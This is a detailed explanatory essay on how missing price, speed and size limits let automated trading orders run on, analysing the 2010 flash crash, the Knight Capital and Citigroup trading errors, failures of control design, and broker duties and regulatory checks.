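Suppose the fund group had told the algorithm not to sell more than 2% below the starting price. Using the 2:40 price of 1,113, the floor would have been about 1,091. The staff reported a fall of about 3% from 2:41 to the end of 2:44, so if the price fell steadily, it reached the floor at about 2:43:40. Aldrich and colleagues report a sharper fall, nearly 5% in three and a half minutes from about 2:42, which gives about 2:43:25. The sale actually began at 2:32, when the price was probably a little higher because the market had been sliding all day. For each 1% that the starting price was higher, the floor would have stopped the algorithm roughly a minute sooner.

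If the algorithm had sold at an even pace from 2:32, it would have sold about 30,000 contracts by about 2:43:30. It probably sold fewer, because volume was rising and most of the 35,000 contracts must have been sold late. If its pace rose steadily from zero, it would have sold about 25,000 by then. Either way, 45,000 to 50,000 contracts, roughly two thirds of the order, would have remained unsold.

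This estimate doesn't establish whether the floor would have prevented the crash. The floor would have taken effect only when the price reached 1,091, after the first 2% of the fall. It would then have removed 5,000 to 10,000 contracts of selling from the last two minutes. That might have mattered a good deal, since it is about as many as all the intermediaries together were ever willing to hold. But other traders were also selling by then, and nobody knows whether they would have stopped.

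The floor would not necessarily have left the order unfinished, either. Kyle and Obizhaeva describe a 5% rise over the ten minutes after the pause. If the price had risen steadily, it would have been back above 1,091 by about 2:52, and the algorithm could have resumed selling. Waiting might have paid well. For example, selling 40,000 contracts at 1,091 instead of 1,075 brings in $32 million more.

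If real bad news had caused the fall, the price floor would have hurt the fund group. The group was selling to protect itself against a falling market, and the algorithm would have stopped selling because the market was falling, leaving about $2.5 billion of shares unprotected. A speed limit suits such a seller better than a price limit, although the choice depends on how urgently the seller needs the protection.

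A price limit can also be too loose to help. Kyle and Obizhaeva recount a sale by the investor George Soros on October 22, 1987, three days after the crash. Just before the stock market opened, a broker received his order to sell 1,200 S&P 500 futures at 200 or better, more than 20% below the previous close of 258. The price plunged to 200, the order went through, and a second identical order followed minutes later. The market rebounded within minutes, and Soros had lost about $60 million. The sale complied with the limit, but the limit allowed a price that hardly anyone would have thought reasonable the day before.

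### Would slower selling have helped?

The same fund group had made a sale at least this large within the previous year. The staff wrote that it combined manual trading that time with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The firm therefore knew how to sell with price and time limits, but the staff did not say whether anyone considered using them on May 6.

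Selling 75,000 contracts evenly over five hours means selling 250 a minute. Capped at that rate, the algorithm would have sold about 3,400 contracts by 2:45:28 instead of 35,000. Unlike the price floor, this cap would have slowed the sale from its first minutes. Intermediaries were prepared to hold 6,000 contracts, so they could have taken all 3,400 even if no investor or arbitrageur had bought any.

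A cap that spread the sale over five hours from 2:32 would have kept the algorithm selling well past the close of the stock market, when far fewer people trade futures. To finish by 4:15, when the exchange took its daily maintenance break, it would have had to sell about 730 contracts a minute. It would then have sold about 9,800 by the time of the pause, which is less than a third of what it actually sold but more than the intermediaries could have absorbed alone.

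Another remedy is to choose a smaller percentage of volume. Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, tested this in a simulated market of computer traders that follow simple rules. Some buy when the price is below their estimate of the asset's value, some follow trends, some trade at random, and some are market makers. The researchers calibrated the model to realistic trading, re-created the 2010 sale, and varied only the seller's percentage of volume. They ran each version many times and recorded the median size of the crash.

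Raising the selling rate to about 5% of volume made the crash deeper, but raising it further hardly changed the depth. Gao and colleagues explain that once the price is low enough, traders who care about value buy everything the seller has left, so selling faster can't push the price much lower. If the real market worked like this, cutting the rate from 9% to 5% would have made very little difference to the crash's depth. The earlier five-hour sale, at 250 contracts a minute, would have been about 4% of ordinary volume, just below the rate at which the depth levels off.

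In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) used a different simulated market and varied the seller's share of volume and the time between its orders. Whether a crash occurred depended critically on both. The pace of selling mattered in both models, but I wouldn't rely on either for an exact safe percentage, since the simulated traders' rules largely determine where the threshold falls.

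Gao and colleagues also changed how often the value-minded traders acted. When these traders could respond as often as the market makers, the crash shrank to a small shock. This fits what happened on May 6 fairly well. The recovery showed that there were buyers for 75,000 contracts, but most of them didn't arrive in the first thirteen minutes.

### The dispute over the seller's role

The market-data firm Nanex gave the best-known defence of the algorithm. Waddell & Reed supplied Nanex with records of its own trades, and Barclays vouched for the data. According to ai-CIO, a magazine for institutional investors, Nanex concluded that the algorithm did most of its selling after the low, during the rebound, and stopped completely when the price fell sharply. Nanex blamed the firms that bought the contracts and then dumped 2,000 or more at a time as fast as they could.

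Nanex and the staff disagree less about timing than they seem to. By the staff's own figures, the seller sold 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts after the pause. But the 35,000 sold earlier were still almost six times the most that intermediaries ever held at once. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, answered Nanex by comparing the sale to the first domino in a row, which fell no harder than the others.

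Nanex also held that the algorithm was entirely passive: it only placed sell orders above the best offer to buy and waited for somebody to accept them. In a 2012 text, reposted by kbit on a traders' forum as *Nanex ~ The SEC Redefines Liquidity (when it's convenient)*, the firm argued that such an algorithm could not have competed with anybody for buyers. Without new buyers, it would have ended the day with contracts unsold. If this is right, a lack of buyers would have limited the algorithm's selling even though nobody had set a price limit.

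Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) also worked with the seller's records in *The flash crash*, but their finding contradicts this description. Kirilenko and colleagues quote them as finding that half of the sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. A market order can't be passive, so at least one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

Even if the algorithm had been wholly passive, that would not prove Nanex right. The 2012 text includes an email exchange with one of Kirilenko's co-authors, who pointed out that high-frequency traders could build up holdings by accepting the algorithm's waiting orders. After they had bought more than 3,000 contracts, they avoided buying more. Nanex reasonably replied that, under the researchers' own definition, the waiting order provides liquidity, and the co-author conceded that their terminology was confusing. But somebody still had to hold each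 contract after the sale, whichever side had waited. Beason and Wahal's data on broker orders also show that waiting orders can move prices before they trade.

The ai-CIO article mentions in passing that the algorithm had a price below which it wouldn't sell, which is hard to reconcile with "without regard to price". If such a floor existed, it did not stop the algorithm from completing the whole order in nineteen minutes.

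Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the link between Chicago and New York. Arbitrageurs normally let a large seller of futures reach buyers in both places. They present what they call suggestive evidence that this link broke down, leaving the seller to rely on buyers in the futures market alone, at great expense. A participation rate based on futures volume does not show whether arbitrageurs are still trading.

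In 2015 US authorities named another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, whom they accused of spoofing, or placing large orders he didn't intend to trade in order to mislead others. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini book, to the millisecond, and found a heavy build-up of sell orders far from the current price. But orders that far away had almost no relation to later price movements, so they considered it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the staff's explanation, a large and disruptive sale in an unsettled market.

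Aldrich and colleagues are careful not to treat consistency as proof. Nobody can rerun the afternoon, and outsiders can't inspect the other algorithms that were trading. They also found that some reported prices for a fund tracking the S&P 500 became increasingly out of date as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. So the five-second pause may not be the only reason the fall ended. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the delays may have been only a symptom of very fast trading.

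### How much of the crash do the missing limits explain?

Kyle and Obizhaeva come closest to measuring how much the speed of the sale mattered. They fitted a market-impact formula to about 400,000 sales and purchases of individual stocks, then extended it to the whole market. For a sale of 75,000 contracts at a normal speed, the formula predicts a fall of 0.61%. The actual fall was more than eight times as large. They attribute the difference mainly to speed, since the sale was about 15 times faster than earlier ones of similar size. They add that sales this large should occur several times a year, usually without a crash.

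The 0.61% prediction is based on the assumptions that futures and shares formed one market and that volatility was the same as in the previous month. Both look questionable for that afternoon. If the futures market was separate from the share market, as Menkveld and Yueshen's account suggests, and daily volatility was 2%, the prediction rises to between 2.35% and 2.91%. Depending on which assumptions are used, between 2.2 and 4.5 percentage points of the 5.12% fall remain to be explained by speed and other factors the formula omits.

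This range is a rough guide at best. The same method predicts a fall of 46% for the 1929 crash, when the market lost 25%, and 17% for the 1987 crash, when it lost 32%. Errors of that size would obscure much of the difference between the two estimates for 2010.

The selling after the pause also suggests that speed doesn't fully explain the crash. The algorithm sold more contracts, at a faster rate, and the price rose. Fast selling was harmful when buyers were scarce, and the missing limits don't explain that scarcity. Still, a sale at the earlier pace would have required far less buying at that point, and the crash in the futures market would probably have been much smaller or would not have happened that afternoon. The missing limit on speed therefore explains a large part of the fall. The missing price floor explains less, because it would have taken effect only after the fall was well under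 way.

The missing price and time limits don't explain the strangest prices of the day. Shares of the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, while the futures were already recovering. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011), in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*, point to exchanges that slowed trading at different times, which may have driven buyers away. A study by Madhavan, summarized in the CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, also links the extreme prices to trading being split among many venues.

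Some of the sellers at those prices were ordinary investors with stop-loss orders. They had chosen the price at which selling should begin, but a basic stop-loss order then becomes a market order, which has no lower limit. Once the usual buyers were gone, the best remaining bids included stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a cent at which nobody expected to trade.

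## Which other missing limits have let automated orders run on?

In 2010, the fund group's algorithm followed its settings, but two later accidents began with a mistake. In 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital kept trading after it had filled customers' orders. In 2022, a trader at the bank Citigroup typed a number into the wrong field. Both firms had many checks on their orders, and regulators later worked out why those checks let so much through.

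### Knight's forgotten code

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, received parent orders and sent child orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.

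Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. The move broke Power Peg. Nobody tested it afterwards, but nobody was using it either, so the fault had no effect for seven years.

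In July 2012, Knight prepared for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. It wrote router code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians copied the new code to the eight servers in stages, but one technician missed the last server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

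On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so the server sent child orders continuously, no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

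Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once the trading had started, engineers looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made those servers run Power Peg too, although undoing a recent change is often a sensible response to a fault. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

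### Why the $2 million limit did nothing

Knight kept an account for trades that its systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which is the combined value of shares bought and shares sold short. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight's unwanted gross position was $6.65 billion. If it built up evenly in this account, it passed the limit in less than a second.

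But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight's main risk-monitoring program showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it sent no automatic alerts. It didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the account growing at the open, but it held positions from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

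Most of Knight's other checks applied to orders before they reached the router, and the 212 customer orders passed them because they were valid. Knight also had a rule that kept an order's price limit within 9.5% of the current market price, but it didn't cover orders like these, which arrived before the open to trade in the opening auction. Even if it had, the router could have kept buying the same shares at ordinary prices.

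The SEC suggested a much simpler check, comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. A customer order for 500 shares can't justify buying 5,000, whatever the price and however much money the firm can afford to risk. This check would not have required anyone to foresee that Power Peg might run again.

Knight already had automatic stops in one of its trading groups, where strategies shut down when they exceeded their limits on profit and loss. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

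### How $58 million became $444 billion

May 2, 2022, was a public holiday in Britain, but markets in much of Europe were open. Citigroup's London trading firm had received a client's request to sell futures on a world share index, and one of its traders wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the order form let the trader enter the size either as a value in dollars or as a number of units of a share index.

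The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders to sell $444 billion of shares.

One field on the form should have exposed the mistake. It multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable that morning, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million, and a minus sign probably didn't look strange on a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one.

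The basket then had to pass two kinds of automatic check. A hard block stops an order and the trader can't override it, whereas a soft block shows a warning that the trader can override. The table shows what happened to the money at these checks and later ones.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
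| Soft blocks stopped | 0 | $0 |
| Citigroup's algorithmic trading system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| The VWAP algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The algorithm sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each order separately, stopping any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed. The average order in the basket the trader intended would have been about $166,000, roughly 12,000 times smaller than the $2 billion limit.

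The algorithmic system refused seven orders because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday, so it was partly luck that kept this $7 billion out of the market.

The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. It spread each order over the rest of the day, so only a small part had reached the market when the trader cancelled the basket nearly 14 minutes later. This slow schedule and the suspensions kept the sale to $1.4 billion, still 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

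The trader discovered the error at 9:07, when a risk system showed that Citigroup had a large and rapidly growing bet against European shares. The trader had expected a position of about $1.1 billion in the other direction, and cancelled the order at 9:10 after several attempts.

Citigroup also had people whose job was to watch for this. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't pass them on. That desk was busy with clients' questions about the falling market, and it called other trading desks and checked the news to find the cause. A second monitoring team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and the team's e-mail arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

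### The limits that London lacked

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. In 2022, it was set at $4 billion. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA concluded that one would have prevented the whole incident.

The New York limit was loose enough to allow a basket 69 times larger than the trader intended. But the mistaken basket was 111 times larger than the limit, so even a limit based on a very rough estimate of a reasonable size would have caught it.

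The block would have needed the basket's value, though. The order triggered London's soft block on baskets above $100 million, but the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", meaning that the system couldn't find the value of the whole basket. A later confirmation box did show a correct total, so the system had usable prices somewhere. A hard block that relied on the failed feed might have had the same problem, unless Citigroup had programmed it to reject any basket whose value it couldn't calculate.

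Another hard block rejected any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, and it would have stopped every order in the basket. But it covered only orders that traders sent to exchanges without an algorithm, and this basket was going to an algorithm.

A control in the algorithmic system originally suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup raised that threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile. The change may well have been reasonable then, since a 5% move was no longer unusual, but nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the incident more than two years later.

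Set at 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's banking supervisor, concludes that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold. That threshold probably wouldn't have stopped the sale altogether, since the index fell by only a little over 4%. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within days and soon introduced a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London.

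### Warnings that traders click through

The trader's order produced 711 warnings, 65 about hard blocks and the rest about soft blocks. They appeared in a single pop-up window that showed 18 at a time, so reading them all would have meant scrolling through about 40 screens. The warning about the basket's total was at the bottom. The window offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without scrolling down.

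Both regulators blamed the design of this window, and a better layout might have helped with the 711 warnings. But the layout doesn't explain why the trader clicked "OK" in the next window, which was short and accurate. That window listed 291 orders with a total value of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times too high. By then the trader had already checked the size once and seen the expected number.

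An incident on the same desk in November 2020 suggests that habit was part of the problem. A trader was buying or selling a basket to hedge a client's $12.5 million trade when a pop-up warned that some orders carried a client's price limit. The trader closed it and carried on, later explaining that such pop-ups appeared frequently. The warning was correct, because a software update had mistakenly applied limits meant for clients' orders to the bank's own trades. The orders filled unusually slowly as a result, but the loss was minor.

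Citigroup's auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody in the region was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. Without that monitoring, managers couldn't easily tell which warnings were useful and which traders had learned to ignore.

People can also remove hard blocks. On August 20, 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned orders that should have waited for a condition into live orders to trade options at $1. The SEC (2015) found that the bank sent about 16,000 of them in less than an hour. Automatic blocks shut off the messages when they came too fast, but an employee lifted several of the blocks. According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), the employee believed he had the authority and nobody objected. About 1.5 million options contracts then traded within minutes of the market's opening.

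A block that one person can't override may still depend on someone else's judgment. At Citigroup, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size in an automated quoting system between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but without the approval step a dangerous increase could have gone unnoticed.

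### Were these omitted constraints?

Knight's customers had stated how many shares they wanted. The software exceeded those amounts because its counter no longer worked. This is the same kind of failure as selling at $35 when the order sets a $36 floor, and a more complete order wouldn't have prevented it.

At Citigroup, the trader knew how much to sell and believed the order was for that amount. If the system had prompted for the size again, the trader would presumably have answered "58 million", which matched both the number in the order and the faulty check figure. The mistake was in the instruction, so an algorithm that followed it perfectly would still have sold far too much.

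"Omitted constraint" is therefore a poor label for what started either accident, though both firms did lack a limit that would hold even if the instruction was wrong or the software didn't follow it correctly. Such a limit also needs its own source of information. The check figure on the trader's screen looked independent, but it was the mistaken entry multiplied by a meaningless price.

A limit in the instruction can still reduce the damage from an unrelated mistake. If the Citigroup trader had guarded against bad prices by setting a minimum for each stock a few percent below the market, the algorithm would have stopped selling the stocks that fell furthest, even though the mistake was in the quantity.

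An earlier accident at Citigroup, in May 2018, fits the label much better. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million size limit. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the desk that handled rejections saw only the purchase in time. It split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no price limit.

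Nobody had told that desk that the purchase made sense only together with the sale. The large unmatched order pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The order had neither a maximum price nor the condition "don't buy unless we can sell". The trader could have specified a maximum price, but the monitoring system could not show that the two orders belonged together.

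Citigroup responded by requiring a senior trading manager to approve any order without a price limit. Somebody therefore has to decide to leave the limit out, though the rule doesn't set one for the trader.

### Four ways for a limit to fail

Citigroup's London desk had never set a hard limit on the value of a basket. In other cases, a limit existed but was too loose, triggered no action, or disappeared when somebody changed the software.

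The investment bank Merrill Lynch had order limits that were far too loose. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, for which Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares. That is about 63 days of normal trading. The SEC linked the bank's weak controls to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

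Some of those orders were much smaller than 5 million shares. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* (2016), a legal summary of the case, describes a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco that was supposed to be spread over the day. A trader sent it all at once by mistake, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013, the bank used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell more than 99%.

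According to SEC Actions, Merrill's periodic reviews confirmed that its controls worked but didn't cover whether the limits were set at sensible levels. Knight's first review under the same rules had a similar weakness, since it mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked. A missing limit goes unnoticed in this kind of review, and a limit that is far too high passes.

In January 2021, Citigroup accidentally disabled a control that blocked duplicate child orders. It had asked its technology team to switch off some other checks in its router because another system was already performing them, and a software bug switched off this control too. In May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock and generated 1,066,493 in all before staff cancelled the parent order. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did, because the disabled control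 couldn't trigger any of the bank's own alerts.

Each type of failure calls for a different test, and a firm that performs only one of them can easily miss the others.

| Failure | Examples | How the firm could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Never set | No hard block on the value of a basket in Citigroup's London office; no check that Knight's router traded only what customers had ordered | Compare desks that do similar work; ask what would stop a plainly absurd order |
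| Set too loosely | Merrill's 5-million-share limit; Citigroup's $2 billion limit per order and its 15% price-move threshold | Compare each limit with the size of ordinary orders; give temporary changes an end date |
| Not linked to any action | Knight's $2 million account limit | Exceed the limit in a test and see whether trading stops |
| Lost when the system changed | Knight's share counter; Citigroup's control on duplicate orders | Test the old functions and controls again after every change |

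Large accidents usually require more than one of these failures. Knight would have lost far less from its missing counter if the account limit had stopped the router. At Citigroup, the price-move threshold mattered only because the basket had already passed every check on its size. Overridden warnings and lifted blocks don't fit the table neatly, because in those cases the limit worked until a person overrode or removed it.

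Testing systems one at a time can also miss gaps between them. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing each system's controls separately and never sending a test order through the whole chain, from the trader's screen to the point where it would reach an exchange.

More recent evidence on whether firms have these limits is fairly encouraging. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money, and all ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. Some were less clear about who was responsible for those checks, or hadn't properly documented which software changes were important enough to need a formal review.

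## Who supplies the limits that a trading client did not state?

The ten firms in the FCA's review trade with their own money, so the people who choose the limits work for the firm that bears the losses. A fund manager who sends an order to a broker's algorithm depends on others for any limit she leaves out. The broker owes her general legal duties and may ask her questions, and regulators and exchanges impose automatic checks. Suppose again that she is selling 300,000 shares at about $40 and would rather keep them than sell below $36, but has left the price field blank.

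### Best execution

A broker that handles a customer's order owes the customer best execution. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises US brokers, describes this duty under US rules. The broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". It can't transfer this duty to another firm, and it must either check each order or conduct "regular and rigorous" reviews of its results.

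BIS notes that MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires brokers to take "all sufficient steps" toward the best possible result. Price, cost, speed and the likelihood of completing the trade all count toward that result. If the client gives a specific instruction, the broker must follow it.

Both duties concern how well the broker sells once the client has decided to sell. If $30 is the best price anywhere, selling at $30 can be best execution. To protect customers, US rules also require brokers to execute their market orders fully and promptly, so a broker who held back an ordinary market order at $36 out of concern for the client might break those rules.

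The failures FINRA lists are of the same kind. Some brokers didn't compare their prices with those in competing markets, and others didn't adequately review each type of order. Neither failure involves selling at a price the customer would have refused.

### "Not held" orders and the law of agency

Large investors usually give their orders on a "not held" basis. The broker may use its own judgment about price and timing, and isn't responsible to the client for missing a better price if it acted with reasonable care. It still owes the client best execution. Under US rules this discretion normally ends with the trading day unless the customer agrees otherwise in writing, although institutions can leave such orders open longer.

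A not-held order therefore lets the broker pause at $36 but doesn't require it to. If the manager has also chosen a 10% participation rate, the software makes most of the decisions left to the broker's discretion, and its formula includes no condition for stopping.

When the broker acts as the client's agent, American courts can also turn to the law of agency. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized that law in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Under section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal, here the client, has stated or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act.

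If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the circumstances the agent has notice of and its duty of loyalty to the principal.

So if the manager mentioned her $36 minimum to the broker on the phone, the broker's knowledge counts even though the price field is blank. If she mentioned it only to colleagues, the broker has to infer what she wants. With the stock at $39, the broker has no reason to question the order. At $30, with no news to explain the fall, a reasonable broker might well suspect that she would want a call. But a seller who must raise cash that day would also leave the price field blank, and a delay could hurt her. The broker therefore has a reason to ask, but can't work out a minimum price from the test alone.

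The phrase "when deciding how to act" is harder to apply when software carries out the order. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the broker remains the agent. But the broker's staff may have made their only decision at 9:30, when they accepted the order. If nobody is watching the order at noon, nobody will reconsider what the client would want, however clear the circumstances have become. A court could ask whether somebody should have been watching, and the answer would depend heavily on the broker's contract with the client.

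In currency trading, the provider may be the client's counterparty rather than its agent. BIS describes one such arrangement, called "riskless principal", in which the client still bears the market risk. People use the term in different ways, and BIS doubts that user agreements clearly state who is responsible for what.

### What brokers ask before, during and after a sale

Brokers also have less formal ways to find out what a client wants. Many keep a profile of each client's usual algorithms, settings and order sizes, and a sales trader (the client's contact at the broker) may call about an order that looks odd. These checks work well for departures from habit, such as an order ten times the usual size, but badly for a limit the client has never needed, because an order without that limit looks like her earlier ones.

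Before a sale, the broker's software can estimate the cost and the risk. Suppose the algorithm will sell evenly over three hours of a 6.5-hour day, and the stock typically moves 2% a day. Leaving market impact aside, the standard deviation of the average sale price is

2% × √(3/6.5) ÷ √3 ≈ 0.8%

That is about $94,000 on this $12 million order. The division by √3 accounts for the declining number of shares exposed as the sale goes on.

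The estimate helps the manager choose an urgency level but is unlikely to make her think of a price floor. By the same arithmetic, a fall to $36 within three hours would be more than seven standard deviations, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. Real prices move that far much more often than a normal distribution predicts, but she can't tell that from the $94,000 figure on her screen.

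After the sale, transaction cost analysis compares the average sale price with a benchmark. Suppose the stock slid from $40 to $30 while the algorithm sold at an average of $35. If the market's average price over those hours was also $35, the analysis shows no cost against that average but a cost of $1.5 million against the starting price. After a day when the price barely moved, neither comparison would show that the order lacked a minimum price.

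According to BIS, some providers of currency algorithms also alert clients during a trade when market conditions change significantly. The client can then speed up, pause or cancel. This is probably the most useful moment to ask, because the manager can see the price and perhaps the news behind it instead of having to imagine a fall to $30. But she has to be at her desk to respond, and in May 2010 most of the fall took less than five minutes.

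Careful clients set some of these limits themselves. Five of the 15 central banks that BIS surveyed used execution algorithms. All five had people overseeing the trades, and most attached limits to their orders, mainly price limits. They also avoided using the algorithms outside their main trading hours.

### Do clients understand the algorithms they use?

The BIS report of 2020 drew on a survey of 70 market participants and interviews with others. It found that providers typically described their algorithms in general terms that were hard to compare, partly because the details are trade secrets. Descriptions of the built-in controls were vague, so it was often unclear who would pay if an algorithm malfunctioned. Yet 64% of the users surveyed could choose among the algorithms of five to ten providers.

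BIS also cites a survey by the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), a forum of central banks and private firms, in which people who didn't use algorithms commonly gave lack of experience and understanding as a reason. This is only indirect evidence about users, since the people who feel least confident with algorithms may not use them at all. BIS's own survey concentrated on large and sophisticated institutions, which probably understand algorithms better than the average client. Neither survey tested whether users could predict what an algorithm would do in a falling market if they left a particular field blank.

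Under EU law, a broker that has to assess whether a service is appropriate for a client may assume that a professional client has the experience and knowledge to understand the risks.

Since the BIS report, the industry has standardized some of the information that clients receive. GFXC (2021) published a common questionnaire about algorithms, partly for less experienced users who might "not know what questions to ask". One of the opening questions in the GFXC's *Algo Due Diligence Template* (2021) is about which parameters or controls the user can adjust. A companion template lists the data that providers should give clients for cost analysis. Providers don't have to use either template, according to the GFXC's *Outcomes of the 3-year Review of the FX Global Code*.

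These templates should make it easier to learn what an algorithm does and to compare providers. But the provider fills in the questionnaire to inform the client, so the provider learns nothing from it about why the client is trading or when she would want to stop.

### Checks that the law requires

Automatic checks apply whether or not the client and broker ever speak. The table sets out the main ones for shares.

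| Safeguard | What it checks | Whom it mainly protects | What it can't take into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 (US) | Credit and capital limits; orders with an unreasonable price or size; duplicates | The broker, other traders and the financial system | Whether the client would rather keep the shares |
| RTS 6 (EU) | The price, value and volume of orders; the number of messages; repeated runs of a strategy | Orderly markets and the firm sending the orders | Why the client is selling, and so what price she would accept |
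| Price bands on US exchanges | Whether a stock is trading too far from its recent average | Everyone trading that stock | Whether this client wants to sell at a price inside the band |
| Market-wide halts in the US | Large one-day falls in the S&P 500 | Everyone trading US shares | Losses in a single stock; a client's need to finish that day |

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. Its text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires checks designed to "systematically limit the financial exposure of the broker or dealer". The broker must control these checks itself, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. SEC staff say the rule aims to protect brokers' own finances, other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system. The rule leaves the credit and capital thresholds to the broker's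 "reasonable business judgment", according to SEC staff answers quoted in a law-firm summary on Mondaq.

The manager's order would easily pass these checks. Her 300,000 shares are less than 5% of the 6.5 million that trade on an ordinary day. As the stock falls toward $30, each child order is priced near the current market, so a check against the market price would not reject it. A cap on the dollar value of orders becomes easier to meet, because the same number of shares is worth less.

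RTS 6, the EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, is more specific about which checks a firm must have. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, lists factors that firms should consider when they set thresholds for these checks. The list includes the type of trading, the instruments and venues, current prices and volatility, and the firm's own risk tolerance, but not a client's reason for trading. When clients send orders to an exchange directly through a broker's systems, the broker must also consider the credit and risk limits it has assigned to each client.

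Exchanges add their own safeguards. In the US, most large companies' stocks can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, though the band is wider near the close. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The manager could use that pause to cancel her order or add a price limit.

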